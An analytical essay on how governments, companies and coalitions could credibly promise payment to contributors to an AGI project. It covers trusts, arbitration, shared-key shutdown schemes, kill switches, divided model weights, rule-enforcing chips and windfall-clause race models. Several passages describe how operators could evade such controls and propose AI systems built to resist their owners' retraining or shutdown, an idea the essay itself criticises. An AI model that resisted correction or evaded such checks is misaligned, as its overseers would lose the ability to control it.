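
A lender's main protection is usually that the ruler will want to borrow again. This fails when the ruler is fighting for survival and cares little about future loans, or finds another source of money. Medieval kings mostly repaid their debts, but Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants could lend on a larger scale. AGI would similarly give a government a new source of labour, leaving the engineers who built it as vulnerable as the old lenders.

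The seventeenth-century Stuart kings were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, then refused to return the principal and paid nothing for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and did not repay the loan until 1628.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside a new tax to pay the interest, and from 1698 a separate fund covered any shortfall. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, handled the government's loans. If the government stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, so a default would also have cut off the next loan.

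Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which was about 40% of national income. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 6–8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% by the 1730s. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to trust the government much more.

The main objection is that this trust took a long time to show up in interest rates. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) finds that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. They also moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well.

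The new institutions may still have helped the government borrow more, even if lenders did not offer it a low interest rate. But an AGI project that expects to succeed within ten years cannot wait forty years for people to trust its rules. It should prefer devices that immediately transfer money or control to someone else.

### Public pledges

The weakest device is a public statement that the promisor will pay. Bostrom suggests that American leaders should pledge not to nationalise an AGI company or impose confiscatory taxes on it, and repeat the pledge periodically. He would prefer laws and treaties, but thinks an informal pledge is better than nothing.

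A pledge works by being embarrassing to break. It may restrain a minister who would otherwise quietly drop the promise to save money. It also gives contributors early warning, because they will notice if a new leader refuses to repeat it. But voters may not mind if the government breaks a promise to a thousand people who are about to become very rich, and a government with AGI may not care what anyone else thinks.

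### Statutes and treaties

A statute is stronger than a minister's promise because the minister cannot repeal it alone. It can also authorise the spending in advance, so a future legislature cannot block the payment simply by leaving it out of the budget. A later legislature can still repeal the statute, but contributors with a contract may then be able to claim damages.

The drafters can make cancellation harder by choosing what happens if nobody acts. Patell and Guest describe how, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a party reported a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. A statute could pay contributors every year unless the legislature voted to stop. Opponents would then need a majority to block the money, instead of supporters needing one to release it, as they do under an ordinary budget.

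A treaty brings in other governments, which can complain or retaliate if one member cheats. It suits a coalition, and Bostrom would also use treaties to protect foreign investors in an American AGI company. But a state can withdraw from a treaty or ignore it, and the other governments may care more about their own payments than the engineer's.

### Contracts with arbitration abroad

A contract can send disputes to arbitrators in another country, so that the promisor's own courts do not decide whether it has to pay. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries will enforce the arbitrators' decision against the loser's assets, with limited exceptions.

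This works well against a company that owns valuable property in several countries, but less well against a state, because foreign courts protect much of a state's property from seizure. The contract should therefore waive as much of that protection as the law allows. Collecting can still take many years. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and ten years later the shareholders were still pursuing Russian property through foreign courts.

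A classified AGI project might also refuse to show its accounts to foreign arbitrators. The parties could agree beforehand on arbitrators with security clearance, or on a rule that the contributor wins if the project withholds the evidence.

### Money or shares in trust

A promisor can hand money or shares to an independent trustee before the contributor starts work. The trustee pays her when the trigger occurs, or returns the property if the project fails. This protects her if the promisor changes its mind, and usually if it later goes bankrupt, because it no longer holds the property.

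A promisor defers payment because it lacks the money now. Forethought points out that an escrow, in which a third party holds assets until the parties meet certain conditions, cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet, but it can hold shares. The thousand engineers' claims come to 1% of the project's profits, so the government could put 1% of the project's shares in trust at the start without spending any cash.

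The trustee would then receive dividends like any other shareholder. The government could still cheat by moving profits out of the project or never declaring a dividend, so the trust deed should include the protections against dilution and reorganisation that a direct claim would need.

To make payment more secure, the trust could hold shares in several outside AI companies. If these shares would rise tenfold if the project built AGI, a deposit of $500,000 per engineer would grow to $5 million, enough to cover a tenth of the $50 million she was promised. If the trustee is 90% likely to pay that part and the government is 50% likely to honour the whole promise, the offer is worth about $0.81 million to her today instead of $0.6 million.

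The deposits for a thousand engineers would cost the government $500 million, and it would get the shares back if the project failed. If it intends to keep its word, it owes each engineer the $5 million anyway. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the shares rise tenfold, which might not happen if competition wiped out the companies' profits.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could also use property in trust as a penalty, by placing assets with a third party and forfeiting them if it broke a commitment. They see three difficulties. A government could wait until it got the assets back and then break the commitment. A deposit that is politically acceptable today may be too small to matter to a country with AGI. And a country with AGI might take the assets by force.

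Their most promising answer to the first difficulty is for the United States to deposit AI chips in a country where it has little control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Because the United States would never need the chips back, there would be no time when it could break the promise without risking them. They also suggest, more speculatively, depositing historical artefacts, which AGI would not make more abundant.

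### Claims that people can sell

Individual contributors may be too weak or scattered to collect what they are owed. If they can sell their claims, the buyers will also have a reason to insist on payment. A bank or pension fund that has bought claims from five hundred engineers can afford better lawyers than any of them, and the government may want to stay on good terms with it.

However, a promise is not safe just because it can be sold. The later Stuarts let people sell government notes, yet in 1672 the Crown stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt. A legislature may also be less willing to pay speculators who bought the claims than to pay the people who did the work.

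North and Weingast use interest rates after 1688 to judge how far lenders trusted the government. A promisor could similarly use the resale prices of suppliers' claims to judge how far people trust its promise, but those prices also reflect how likely AGI is and when it might arrive. Sussman and Yafeh's finding that British and Dutch rates moved together illustrates why a single price can mislead.

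A project could gauge how much buyers trust the government to pay by issuing two kinds of claim with the same trigger and payment date. One would be fully backed by a trust, and the other would depend only on the government's word. Suppose the backed claim sells for ten cents per dollar promised and the other for six. If buyers are sure that the trustee would pay, and the claims are equally easy to sell, buyers put the chance that the government would keep its promise if the trigger occurred at about 60%. If the second price fell to three cents while the first stayed at ten, that chance would have halved to about 30%.

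The government could use this price to decide when to strengthen the promise. For example, it might agree to move more shares into the trust whenever the ratio stayed below 70% for three months. Such a rule should use an average of many sales so that nobody could trigger it with a few low-priced trades.

### Ownership by influential people

Bostrom's plan to protect AGI companies by selling shares to influential people assumes it matters who holds the shares. Later work on the English case supports this. Stasavage (2001), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that giving more people a veto can make a government's promises more credible, but that this depends on the political parties' interests. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, thinks the main achievement of the post-1688 settlement was a solid coalition of elites rather than secure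 property rights.

Wide ownership mainly protects shareholders against special taxes and nationalisation. That protection may fail if AGI makes the government less dependent on its elites, or if the government pays the most influential owners and cheats the rest.

### Assets in several countries

An AGI company can put data centres and intellectual property abroad so that its home government cannot seize everything. Bostrom suggests learning from oil and mining companies, which have long had to protect themselves in countries with unstable governments. For example, an overseas holding company could own some of the intellectual property.

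Under Forethought's plan, half of the international project's computing capacity would be outside the United States. Suppose the project earns $500 billion a year and profits are proportional to computing capacity. The United States, with 52% of the equity, would receive $260 billion a year by keeping the agreement. If it seized the whole project but lost the foreign data centres, it would earn $250 billion a year, which is $10 billion less.

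The balance would not last if the United States could quickly build more data centres, which AGI might help it do. The threat to shut down data centres also mainly protects the countries that host them. Those countries are unlikely to shut one down if the project fails to pay an engineer.

Dispersal protects chips better than model weights, because the home government can keep a copy of the weights when it sends one abroad. It also creates the risk that a host country could seize the project's property for its own benefit. Spreading the data centres over several countries limits what any one of them could take.

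### Bostrom's shared-key scheme

Bostrom proposes that several countries should be able to stop an AGI company's data centres, without relying on hosts to seize chips, if the US government tries to expropriate their investors. Each of M countries gets a secret cryptographic key and uses it to sign messages to the data centres at regular intervals. The data centres keep running only while they receive at least N valid messages.

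Suppose each of the nine founding members in Forethought's plan holds a key, and the data centres need messages from four of them to run (M = 9, N = 4). If five countries withhold their messages, four still arrive and work continues. If six do, only three arrive and the data centres stop. In general, M − N + 1 countries have to act together to halt operation.

If the United States tried to take the shares of all eight partners, the partners could easily stop the data centres. But it would need only three of them to keep the data centres running, and it might be able to buy their help. The eight partners together hold 15% of the equity, so each receives about $9.4 billion a year from profits of $500 billion. If the United States took the shares of five partners, it would gain about $47 billion a year. It could spend $28 billion of that to double the payments to the other three and keep the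 remaining $19 billion.

Raising N to 6 makes this much less attractive. The United States would then need five accomplices and could cheat only three partners. It would save $28 billion, but doubling the payments to the five would cost $47 billion.

A higher N also makes it easier to stop the data centres by accident or for a bad reason. The table assumes that each country independently fails to send its message 5% of the time.

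| Messages needed (N) | Countries needed to halt operation | Partners the United States needs to continue | Chance of an accidental halt each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | About 1 in 870,000 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | About 1 in 1,600 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 37% |

An attack on the communications network could block many messages at once, so the real risk would be higher than these figures. The project could reduce this risk by sending each message over several networks and allowing a few days' grace before stopping.

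The partners could credibly threaten a short halt even if they were still getting some money. If the project paid a country half of what it owed, each day of the halt would cost the country about $13 million in income and the project about $1.4 billion in profit.

The scheme fails if the operator can remove the part of the system that checks the messages, or run the AI in another data centre without that check. Inspectors would have to examine the data centres and look for secret ones. The engineer also has no key. The founders could give one to a trustee for the staff, but the trustee could not stop anything without help from other countries.

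### Kill switches and divided weights

Forethought would give the founders' leaders kill switches, and here too the question is how many should have to agree. If any one leader could use a switch, the United States would find it very hard to ignore, but one reckless leader could stop the whole project. Requiring several leaders to agree would make it more like Bostrom's scheme.

Forethought's plan would divide the encrypted model weights among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. If this is technically feasible, it would stop the United States from taking a stored copy and running it elsewhere.

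A method called secret sharing can divide a decryption key so that only a large enough group of holders can recover it. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and find the key, but one person alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. With a suitable curve that takes six points to determine, any six of nine founders could recover the key, but fewer could not.

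Dividing the encryption key protects the weights only while they are in storage. The chips need the weights in a usable form to run the model, and whoever controls those chips might be able to copy the weights. The founders would therefore need secure hardware as well as encryption, because dividing the key would no longer protect anybody once a usable copy escaped.

A power to shut down the project can also be used to extort it. Four founders could refuse to decrypt a new model until they received a larger share of the profits. Hackers might trigger a kill switch, or leaders might use one because they wrongly believed the United States had broken the agreement. If hospitals and power grids depended on the AI by then, shutting it down could do far more damage than an unpaid debt.

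The founders could reduce these dangers with a few rules. Except in an emergency, an independent panel should have to find that a serious breach has occurred before a country can stop the data centres. The first halt should last no more than a day or two, and essential services should keep running on a separate system. The panel should also be able to penalise a country that stops the data centres without good reason, for example by reducing its profits.

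### Chips that enforce agreed rules

A more flexible approach would be to build the agreement into the chips. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a proposed chip with a secure processor that monitors the instructions going in and out and blocks any that break the agreed rules. For instance, it could stop a training run that was too large. The chip would disable itself if somebody tampered with it, and a quorum of countries would have to approve any change to the rules.

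Such chips could check compliance without sending details of the work to a rival. They matter because ordinary inspections reveal less about AI than about nuclear fuel. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched uranium, but a chip's past computations leave no physical trace.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest using the chips to support agreements that give countries subsidised access to AI in return for not building frontier models. The chips would help to verify that those countries complied. To protect a contributor paid in access, the chips would also have to verify that the provider was supplying the promised model. They could confirm that the government had paid an engineer only if a reliable source supplied that information.

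The idea builds on existing technology. iPhones already have a separate secure processor for sensitive data, and manufacturers have used tamper-resistant enclosures for more than 20 years. But Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the full system might still take several years to develop.

### AI arbiters

The AI arbiters that Forethought suggests for disputes could also decide whether a payment is due. The parties could choose a current or future model from a developer they both roughly trust. A model has no personal relationship with either side, its biases may be easier to audit than a judge's, and it could build a reputation by deciding many similar cases.

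An AI arbiter would be particularly useful for a secret project. It could read the classified accounts and report only whether the engineer's payment was correct. But the project might give it false accounts or secretly change the model, and the parties would have to negotiate the choice of model and wording. Somebody would also have to act on the ruling, and a trustee that already holds the money could do so immediately.

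### AI systems that bind their owners

Forethought also describes AI systems that would carry out an agreement even if the party that built them later objected. Each side could install systems able to damage its own assets if it broke the agreement, and let the other side inspect them. The idea resembles the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for retaliating after a nuclear attack, but AI could match its response to the size of the breach.

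A government could use a much milder version to pay contributors. An AI system with control of a bank account could calculate the engineers' share of profits every quarter and send the money, even if a new minister told it to stop. This would protect the engineers if the government changed its mind, as long as the government could not retrain the system, replace it or empty the account first.

The engineer would have trouble checking any of this. Patell and Guest explain that a rival has to be confident both that the known AI systems will behave as promised and that there are no secret ones. A system that passes a test today may not keep behaving that way, since someone with access to a model's weights can often cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests. A well-behaved system might also help build a successor that ignores the agreement.

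If an AI system were made to resist all later changes, its developers might be unable to correct a dangerous mistake. For an ordinary debt, it is safer to let them change the AI and have an independent trustee hold the money.

### Staged deals

If a promisor and a contributor divide their deal into small stages, neither has to trust the other with much at once. Forethought applies this idea to two great powers that agree to grow in proportion. Each watches the other and retaliates if the other tries to take more than its share. This works only if each can observe the other's resources, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future.

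Suppose one power could gain 5 units by cheating but would then lose 3 units of cooperation in each later year. If it values each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's, the lost cooperation is worth 27 units today, so cheating would leave it worse off. But if it expects to dominate its rival after a year and no longer need cooperation, it would lose only 2.7 units, which is less than it would gain by cheating.

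Cold War arms-control treaties took a similar approach, using satellites and inspections to reveal breaches. Forethought worries that a country could secretly amass the technology for a decisive advantage, which would make an AI agreement harder to monitor.

Contributing in stages protects a contributor mainly before AGI is built. A chip supplier can deliver one batch at a time and stop if the project misses a payment. An engineer who receives part of her pay every month can likewise stop working if a payment is missed. The threat to stop will mean little after AGI, so by then a third party should be holding whatever the project still owes.

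Two powers could also build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial, AI-controlled military that would act against whichever side broke the agreement. In the past, an enforcer strong enough to do this would have been an irresistible target for capture. Forethought thinks joint design could in principle make an AI system tamper-proof and easy to verify, but that is close to assuming the hardest part of the problem is solved.

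### How the United States could bind itself

Patell and Guest, of the research groups GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divide their proposals into steps the United States could start taking soon and much more speculative ones. They think no single step would reassure a rival, but several together might.

Nearer-term steps include conducting regular diplomacy, appointing leaders with a record of restraint, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. The government could also set public procedures for changing those documents and audit any model that no longer had to follow them.

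Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and narrow the exceptions that let a president delay reporting covert action. The government could also stop using a special status that lets it hide details of the most secret weapons programmes from all but a few members of Congress and their staff.

If a secret AGI project owed its engineers money, a wider group in Congress should be able to see whether it was paying them. The people supervising the payments should also have a record of honouring public debts, although a good record doesn't guarantee that someone will behave well with AGI.

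The more speculative proposals include depositing chips abroad and building weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. A third is automatic degradation, in which the United States would lose important assets, such as power to its military data centres, if a system detected that it had launched a first strike. Rivals could try to trigger the system with false evidence. An override would reduce the danger of a false alarm, but it might also let the United States escape the penalty after a real first strike.

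Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to adopt these measures today. They are least optimistic when rivals feel certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. If rivals are unsure, as they probably would be, slightly more confidence in its promise might be enough to prevent a war.

A promise to pay contributors should be easier to secure than a promise not to dominate other countries, because the government would gain less by breaking it. Cheating the project's thousand engineers would gain the government about 1% of the project's profits, whereas attacking its rivals might gain it control of the world. Deposits could therefore be large enough to secure the promise to pay even if they are far too small to secure the promise not to dominate.

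### Which devices suit which promisor

A company should start by putting shares in trust and agreeing to arbitration abroad. A government should pass a statute that orders payment and then back part of the promise with a trust. A coalition can add data centres in several countries and, once the technology is good enough, shared keys. A philanthropist's best choice is to transfer shares to a trustee before anyone starts work.

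The table lists the devices roughly from weakest to strongest, followed by the AI-based ones and staged deals. The judgements about availability are inferred from the technology and law described above.

| Device | Promisors it suits | Available now? |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | All | Yes |
| Statute with funding built in | Governments | Yes, if the legislature agrees |
| Treaty | Coalitions | Yes, but slow to negotiate |
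| Contract with arbitration abroad | Companies, and states that waive immunity | Yes |
| Money or shares in trust | All, especially companies and philanthropists | Yes |
| Tradable claims | Companies and governments | Yes for companies; the US government would probably need a new law |
| Ownership by influential people | Companies | Yes |
| Assets in several countries | Companies and coalitions | Yes, within export and security rules |
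| Shared keys and kill switches | Coalitions | Partly; signing messages is routine, but preventing the operator from removing the check is not |
| Divided model weights | Coalitions | Partly; protecting weights in use is harder than protecting stored ones |
| Chips that enforce agreed rules | Coalitions and rival states | No, perhaps in several years |
| AI arbiter | All, especially secret projects | As an adviser, but not yet as the final judge of a large claim |
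| AI that binds its owner | Governments and rival states | No, because outsiders could not verify it |
| Staged deal | All, while they still need the contributor | Yes |

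## Checking the effects on racing, safety and fairness

A promise can be bad for everyone else even if contributors believe it. It could bring AGI sooner, give staff a reason to hide dangers, or make a small group enormously rich. A promisor should check for these effects before strengthening its promise.

### Moving resources or adding to them

Hiring an engineer from an AI company for a government project doesn't change the number of people building AI, but hiring a physicist who has never worked on AI increases it. Moving resources between projects may strengthen a careful project at the expense of a careless one, while adding to the total may make AGI arrive sooner.

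| Input | Mostly moves resources | Mostly adds to them |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | An engineer leaves a rival company | A physicist leaves another field |
| Compute | The project rents a data centre that a rival wanted | A guaranteed order persuades TSMC to build a factory |
| Data | A publisher ends a rival's licence and gives the project an exclusive one | A hospital opens its archive for the first time |
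| Money | An investor sells a rival's shares to buy new shares in the project | An investor brings in money from outside the industry |

Moving resources from companies to the project can also increase the total indirectly. If the project hires 1,000 engineers from companies, and the companies fill 400 of the vacancies from outside the field, the field gains 400 engineers. A company might also use the money it saves on salaries to buy chips. A promisor that wants to avoid hastening AGI should therefore track both whom it recruits and how its rivals respond to losing people.

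### Accepting faster progress in return for control

Members of Forethought's international project would stop their own frontier training and pay for much larger runs together, so the project would both redirect existing resources and add new ones. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but considers it worthwhile if the developers gain more control, including the ability to stop and start.

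His reason is that extra time will be more useful once AI can do research, because far more labour will then be available for safety work. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety today, and AI will later do the work of 100,000. Bringing AGI forward by a year would lose 1,000 researcher-years of safety work, but a three-month pause later would gain 25,000. MacAskill thinks AI systems that do research at roughly human level could help even if their goals were not quite what developers intended, because people could control them or pay them.

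The trade works only if the project gets a large enough lead to pause. Bostrom doubts that any currently feasible joint international project would be big enough to get a commanding lead, unless governments also agreed to stop competing projects. The original Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union and its allies from building a competing system, Intersputnik. If a rival is only a month behind, the project cannot pause for three months without losing its lead, and it will have brought AGI forward for nothing.

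Even with a large lead, AI labour would not help much with some preparations. Legislatures and treaty negotiators may need as many months once AI can do research as they did before. Contributors waiting to be paid could also press the project not to pause.

MacAskill has grown more hesitant about the project because two of his views have changed. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals. Both changes weaken the case for making large sacrifices for control.

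Some people don't see earlier AGI as a drawback. In a discussion of his paper, Bostrom argued that people alive today would have a longer life expectancy with AGI even if the chance of making it safe were quite small. For example, if safe AGI gave everyone 1,000 more years, a 10% chance of it would give people 100 more years on average, compared with perhaps 40 without AGI. The reader he was answering would refuse to bet humanity's survival even at 99 to 1, because extinction is permanent and most people have never agreed to the risk. A promisor that agrees with the reader should avoid adding resources, however much control it expects in return.

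### How sharing the winnings could make a race safer

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) ask whether companies racing to build AI would be more careful if the winner had to give away much of its profit. They start from an earlier model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

Each firm in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is c − s, and the firm with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. If there is a disaster, every firm gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the firms' enmity. An enmity of 0.5 means a firm considers losing to a rival half as bad as a disaster.

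Suppose there are two firms, the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability, and the enmity e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower must cut its own to just under 0.2 to win. That would give it almost a 0.2 chance of getting 1, which is worth almost 0.2. If it accepts defeat, it has a 0.4 chance of getting 0.5, which is worth 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. But if the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 for losing. The leader can therefore go no higher than 0.4 without being overtaken. In general, its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

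Now suppose both firms pledge to donate part of any winnings to good causes. In the model, donation enmity is the measure of how much they dislike this. A value of 0.2 means that a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to either firm, whoever wins. A dollar the rival keeps is worth only 50 cents to the follower, so the follower minds losing less when the rival gives more away. It also gains less by winning, so it has less reason to take risks to overtake, and the leader can be safer. The table applies the model's formulas to this example.

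| Share of winnings pledged | Leader's safety level | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The pledge makes a disaster less likely, so both firms do better with it even though the winner gives away most of its profit. To stop firms from waiting for others to sign first, the clause takes effect only once every competitor has joined.

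Firms could sign before they know who is ahead. In Bova and colleagues' main example, which has two firms and an enmity of 0.5, the firms would pledge everything if their donation enmity were at most about 0.4. By the same formulas, the limit for five firms would be about 0.67, because their race would be more dangerous without a clause.

Firms could also sign after learning each other's capabilities. In the two-firm example above, some clause would suit both firms at any donation enmity up to about 0.71, unless one is so far ahead that it can already choose full safety. That firm would gain nothing from joining. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that signed before knowing who was ahead would rarely want to withdraw once they found out, though the leader might ask for a smaller pledge.

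### Why the result may not apply to contributors

Bova and colleagues call the clause credible because firms would rarely want to leave it during the race. They assume in their model that the winner pays afterwards. They accept that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but reply that firms would gain so much from the clause that they have a strong reason to find a credible way to commit. This does not show that such a way exists. If both firms thought the winner had only a 50% chance of honouring the 65% pledge, they would act as if the pledge were about 33%, and the leader's safety level would be about 0.55 instead of 1.

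Payments to contributors are also much smaller than the pledges in the model. Suppose a losing firm sees no benefit in its rival paying engineers rather than keeping the money. If contributors got 20% of the winnings, the leader's safety level would rise only from 0.40 to 0.45. If they got 1%, like the thousand engineers in the earlier example, the safety level would hardly change.

Unlike donations, a promise to contributors is meant to change the firms' capabilities, which could have a larger effect. If the leader hires enough of the follower's staff to move 0.05 of capability, its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 and its safety level from 0.4 to 0.6. If the follower hires the leader's staff instead, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the safety level to 0.2. By this reasoning, a careful project that is behind could make the race more dangerous by recruiting from the leader, unless it then overtook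 the leader by a wide margin. If both firms gain equally, the safety level stays the same, but AGI presumably arrives sooner.

The donations also benefit people no matter which project wins, whereas an engineer whose claim depends on her own project wants that project to win. She would have less reason to race if she held shares in all the competing companies. Bostrom similarly thinks that letting rival powers buy shares in an American AGI company could slightly slow those powers' own AGI efforts, but would not currently be enough to stop them.

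These are theoretical results about firms that choose their level of safety once and compete for a single prize, so the direction of the effects is more useful to a designer than the exact numbers.

### Making payment depend on safety

A promisor can encourage care more directly by paying only if the project meets agreed safety conditions. For example, the conditions could require an independent team to complete certain tests before deployment, and require the project to fix any serious problem the team finds. Since tests can miss problems, the promisor might also hold back half of the payment for two years after deployment.

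Such conditions make a claim less attractive. If the engineer thinks the project has an 80% chance of meeting them, her chance of payment falls from 8% to 6.4%, and the $50 million promise is worth about $0.46 million to her instead of $0.6 million. The conditions also give a government a new way to escape its debt, by failing its own tests. Any money that contributors lose should therefore go to an independent charity, not back to the promisor.

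Safety conditions work best for people who can affect safety. A chip supplier has little influence over how the project tests its AI, so attaching a safety condition to the supplier's claim would lower the claim's value without making anyone much more careful.

Another approach is to pay people as much for stopping as for succeeding. Forethought's plan does something like this for countries by giving equity to those that stay out of frontier training. It also pays countries that never had a frontier project, which is sensible because paying only those that abandoned a dangerous project would give others a reason to start one.

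Paying a project's staff for a safety stop is harder, because a project that stops may never have any profit, so someone would have to set the money aside in advance. As in the evaluator's case, the engineer's claim would be worth about $5.4 million to her near the end of the project. A cash payment of that size would make her financially indifferent between stopping and going ahead. For a thousand engineers this comes to $5.4 billion, about half a percent of a $1 trillion training run. An independent panel would have to confirm that the project stopped because of danger, or a project that had simply failed could claim the money too.

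### The incentive to hide problems

Suppose the engineer finds a flaw shortly before deployment, and nobody else knows about it. She thinks it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would make her claim worthless. If she stays silent, the claim is worth about $4.5 million to her. If she reports the flaw, the danger disappears, but the project has a 50% chance of ending, which lowers the value of her claim to about $1.8 million.

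She may well report it anyway, because she cares about more than money. But her colleagues also have claims, and some may be sure she is exaggerating. Safety evaluators would face the same pressure if the project did not pay them in cash.

A badly written safety condition would make this worse. If everyone lost their payment whenever the project found a serious flaw, a thousand people would have a reason to avoid finding one. The condition should penalize concealment but allow payment if staff report the flaw and fix it. The project could also reward people for confirmed reports. In this example, $2 million in cash would more than cover the engineer's loss from reporting the flaw.

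Claims may also silence people outside the project. A reader of Bostrom's paper argued that investing in a leading AI company is a moral hazard, because the investor can then lose a great deal by criticising the company or supporting regulation. The reader also believed that companies exclude investors who criticise them from later funding rounds. A hospital or chip supplier with a large claim could face similar pressure, so the contract should state that public criticism never affects payment.

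### Whether contributors deserve such rewards

The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion because he didn't want to encourage another AI company that might add to existential risk. By August 2025, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Commenting on Bostrom's paper, Wei Dai objected that open global investment seemed to legitimise vast rewards for founders and early investors, who in his view had made the future more dangerous. He considered this unfair and a bad incentive, since people who hold back out of caution get nothing.

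Bostrom replied that financial rewards elsewhere in the economy have little to do with whether somebody increases existential risk, and asked whether AGI needs a different standard. People invested their time and money under the existing rules, so he thinks there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. People who disapprove of them could instead give them less moral praise. Governments could also raise taxes on extreme wealth, for example by adding ten percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion. A rate close to 100% would amount to confiscation and be incompatible with his model.

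His argument against retroactive confiscation is reasonable for people who already own shares. It is much weaker for a new promise, because nobody has relied on it yet and the promisor can still choose whom to reward. The promisor could exclude people with a record of ignoring safety rules, or offer claims only to those who move to a more careful project. The proposed tax would do little about Wei Dai's objection, since very few early investors will gain more than $1 trillion.

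Another reader suggested that governments buy only existing shares, so that their money would not speed up AI development. This might avoid giving AI companies more resources, but the sellers would often be the early investors whose rewards Wei Dai objects to.

Bostrom defends wide share ownership mainly by comparing it with a project owned by the US government, which would spread the gains less evenly. He estimates that the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything, is about 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide. It would be about 0.96 if every American had an equal stake in a national project and foreigners had none, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population.

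However, that estimate is for shares in general. Founders, staff and early investors own much of today's AI companies, so the gains from AGI could be much more concentrated. The coefficient also doesn't capture Wei Dai's point. Giving 1% of a national project's profits to a thousand engineers would leave the coefficient at about 0.96, but people could still strongly object to who those engineers were.

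### People with nothing to offer

A promise to contributors doesn't benefit people who have no chips, scarce data or useful skills to offer. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence as shareholders, but thinks they might have even less under a national project. Governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

Even poor countries that do contribute have reason to doubt that they will benefit. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that countries in the Global South have supplied genetic resources for research elsewhere but usually haven't received the resulting benefits, such as products for fighting pandemics. They expect AI benefit sharing to reinforce the power of the United States and China unless other countries can make demands of their own. India might be able to, because it is OpenAI's second-largest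 market, but most poor countries have nothing comparable to bargain with.

For countries with little to contribute, a share that requires no contribution is worth more than an invitation to contribute. Under Forethought's plan, the 10% of equity for countries in good standing would pay $50 billion a year if profits were $500 billion. If 190 countries qualified, one with 10 million people would get about $160 million, or $16 per person. It could easily meet the main condition, which is not to do a frontier training run, because it couldn't afford one anyway. A promisor that sets aside such a share at the start will also find it easier to defend large payments to engineers.

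### Fixing shares before people understand them

Any promise made before AGI risks dividing a large part of the future among people who don't yet understand what they are getting or giving up. Forethought compares this to letting children sign long employment contracts or take on debt. A person might sell her share of future resources cheaply because she can't imagine a use for it, and later discover many. If AGI has taken over most work by then, she could not earn back what she lost.

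Most Russian citizens quickly sold their vouchers, which shows that an equal initial division may not last. Explaining the vouchers better might not have been enough, because many people needed the cash. Citizens could also sell off early claims on AGI if engineers and investors understood the claims and most citizens did not.

However, waiting until people are wiser would make some good agreements impossible, because people cannot insure one another against a result they already know. Forethought also thinks early deals between great powers could lead to a less concentrated and more morally diverse future. If several groups with different values each control some resources, they can trade, whereas a single winner could impose its values on everyone.

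Forethought favours allowing some early deals, starting with the most clearly beneficial. It suggests caps, rules for voiding unwise bargains, and tests of whether people understand an agreement before they sign it. It considers deals relatively safe when people stake wealth they already have, and is more cautious about those that commit a large part of someone's future income.

A small, temporary promise to contributors can avoid much of this danger. The thousand engineers would together receive 1% of profits for ten years, after which society could divide the money differently. Forethought's draft treaty poses more of this danger because it allocates all of a project's equity before anybody knows what AGI will make possible, and the largest shareholders may be able to keep that division when the interim terms end.
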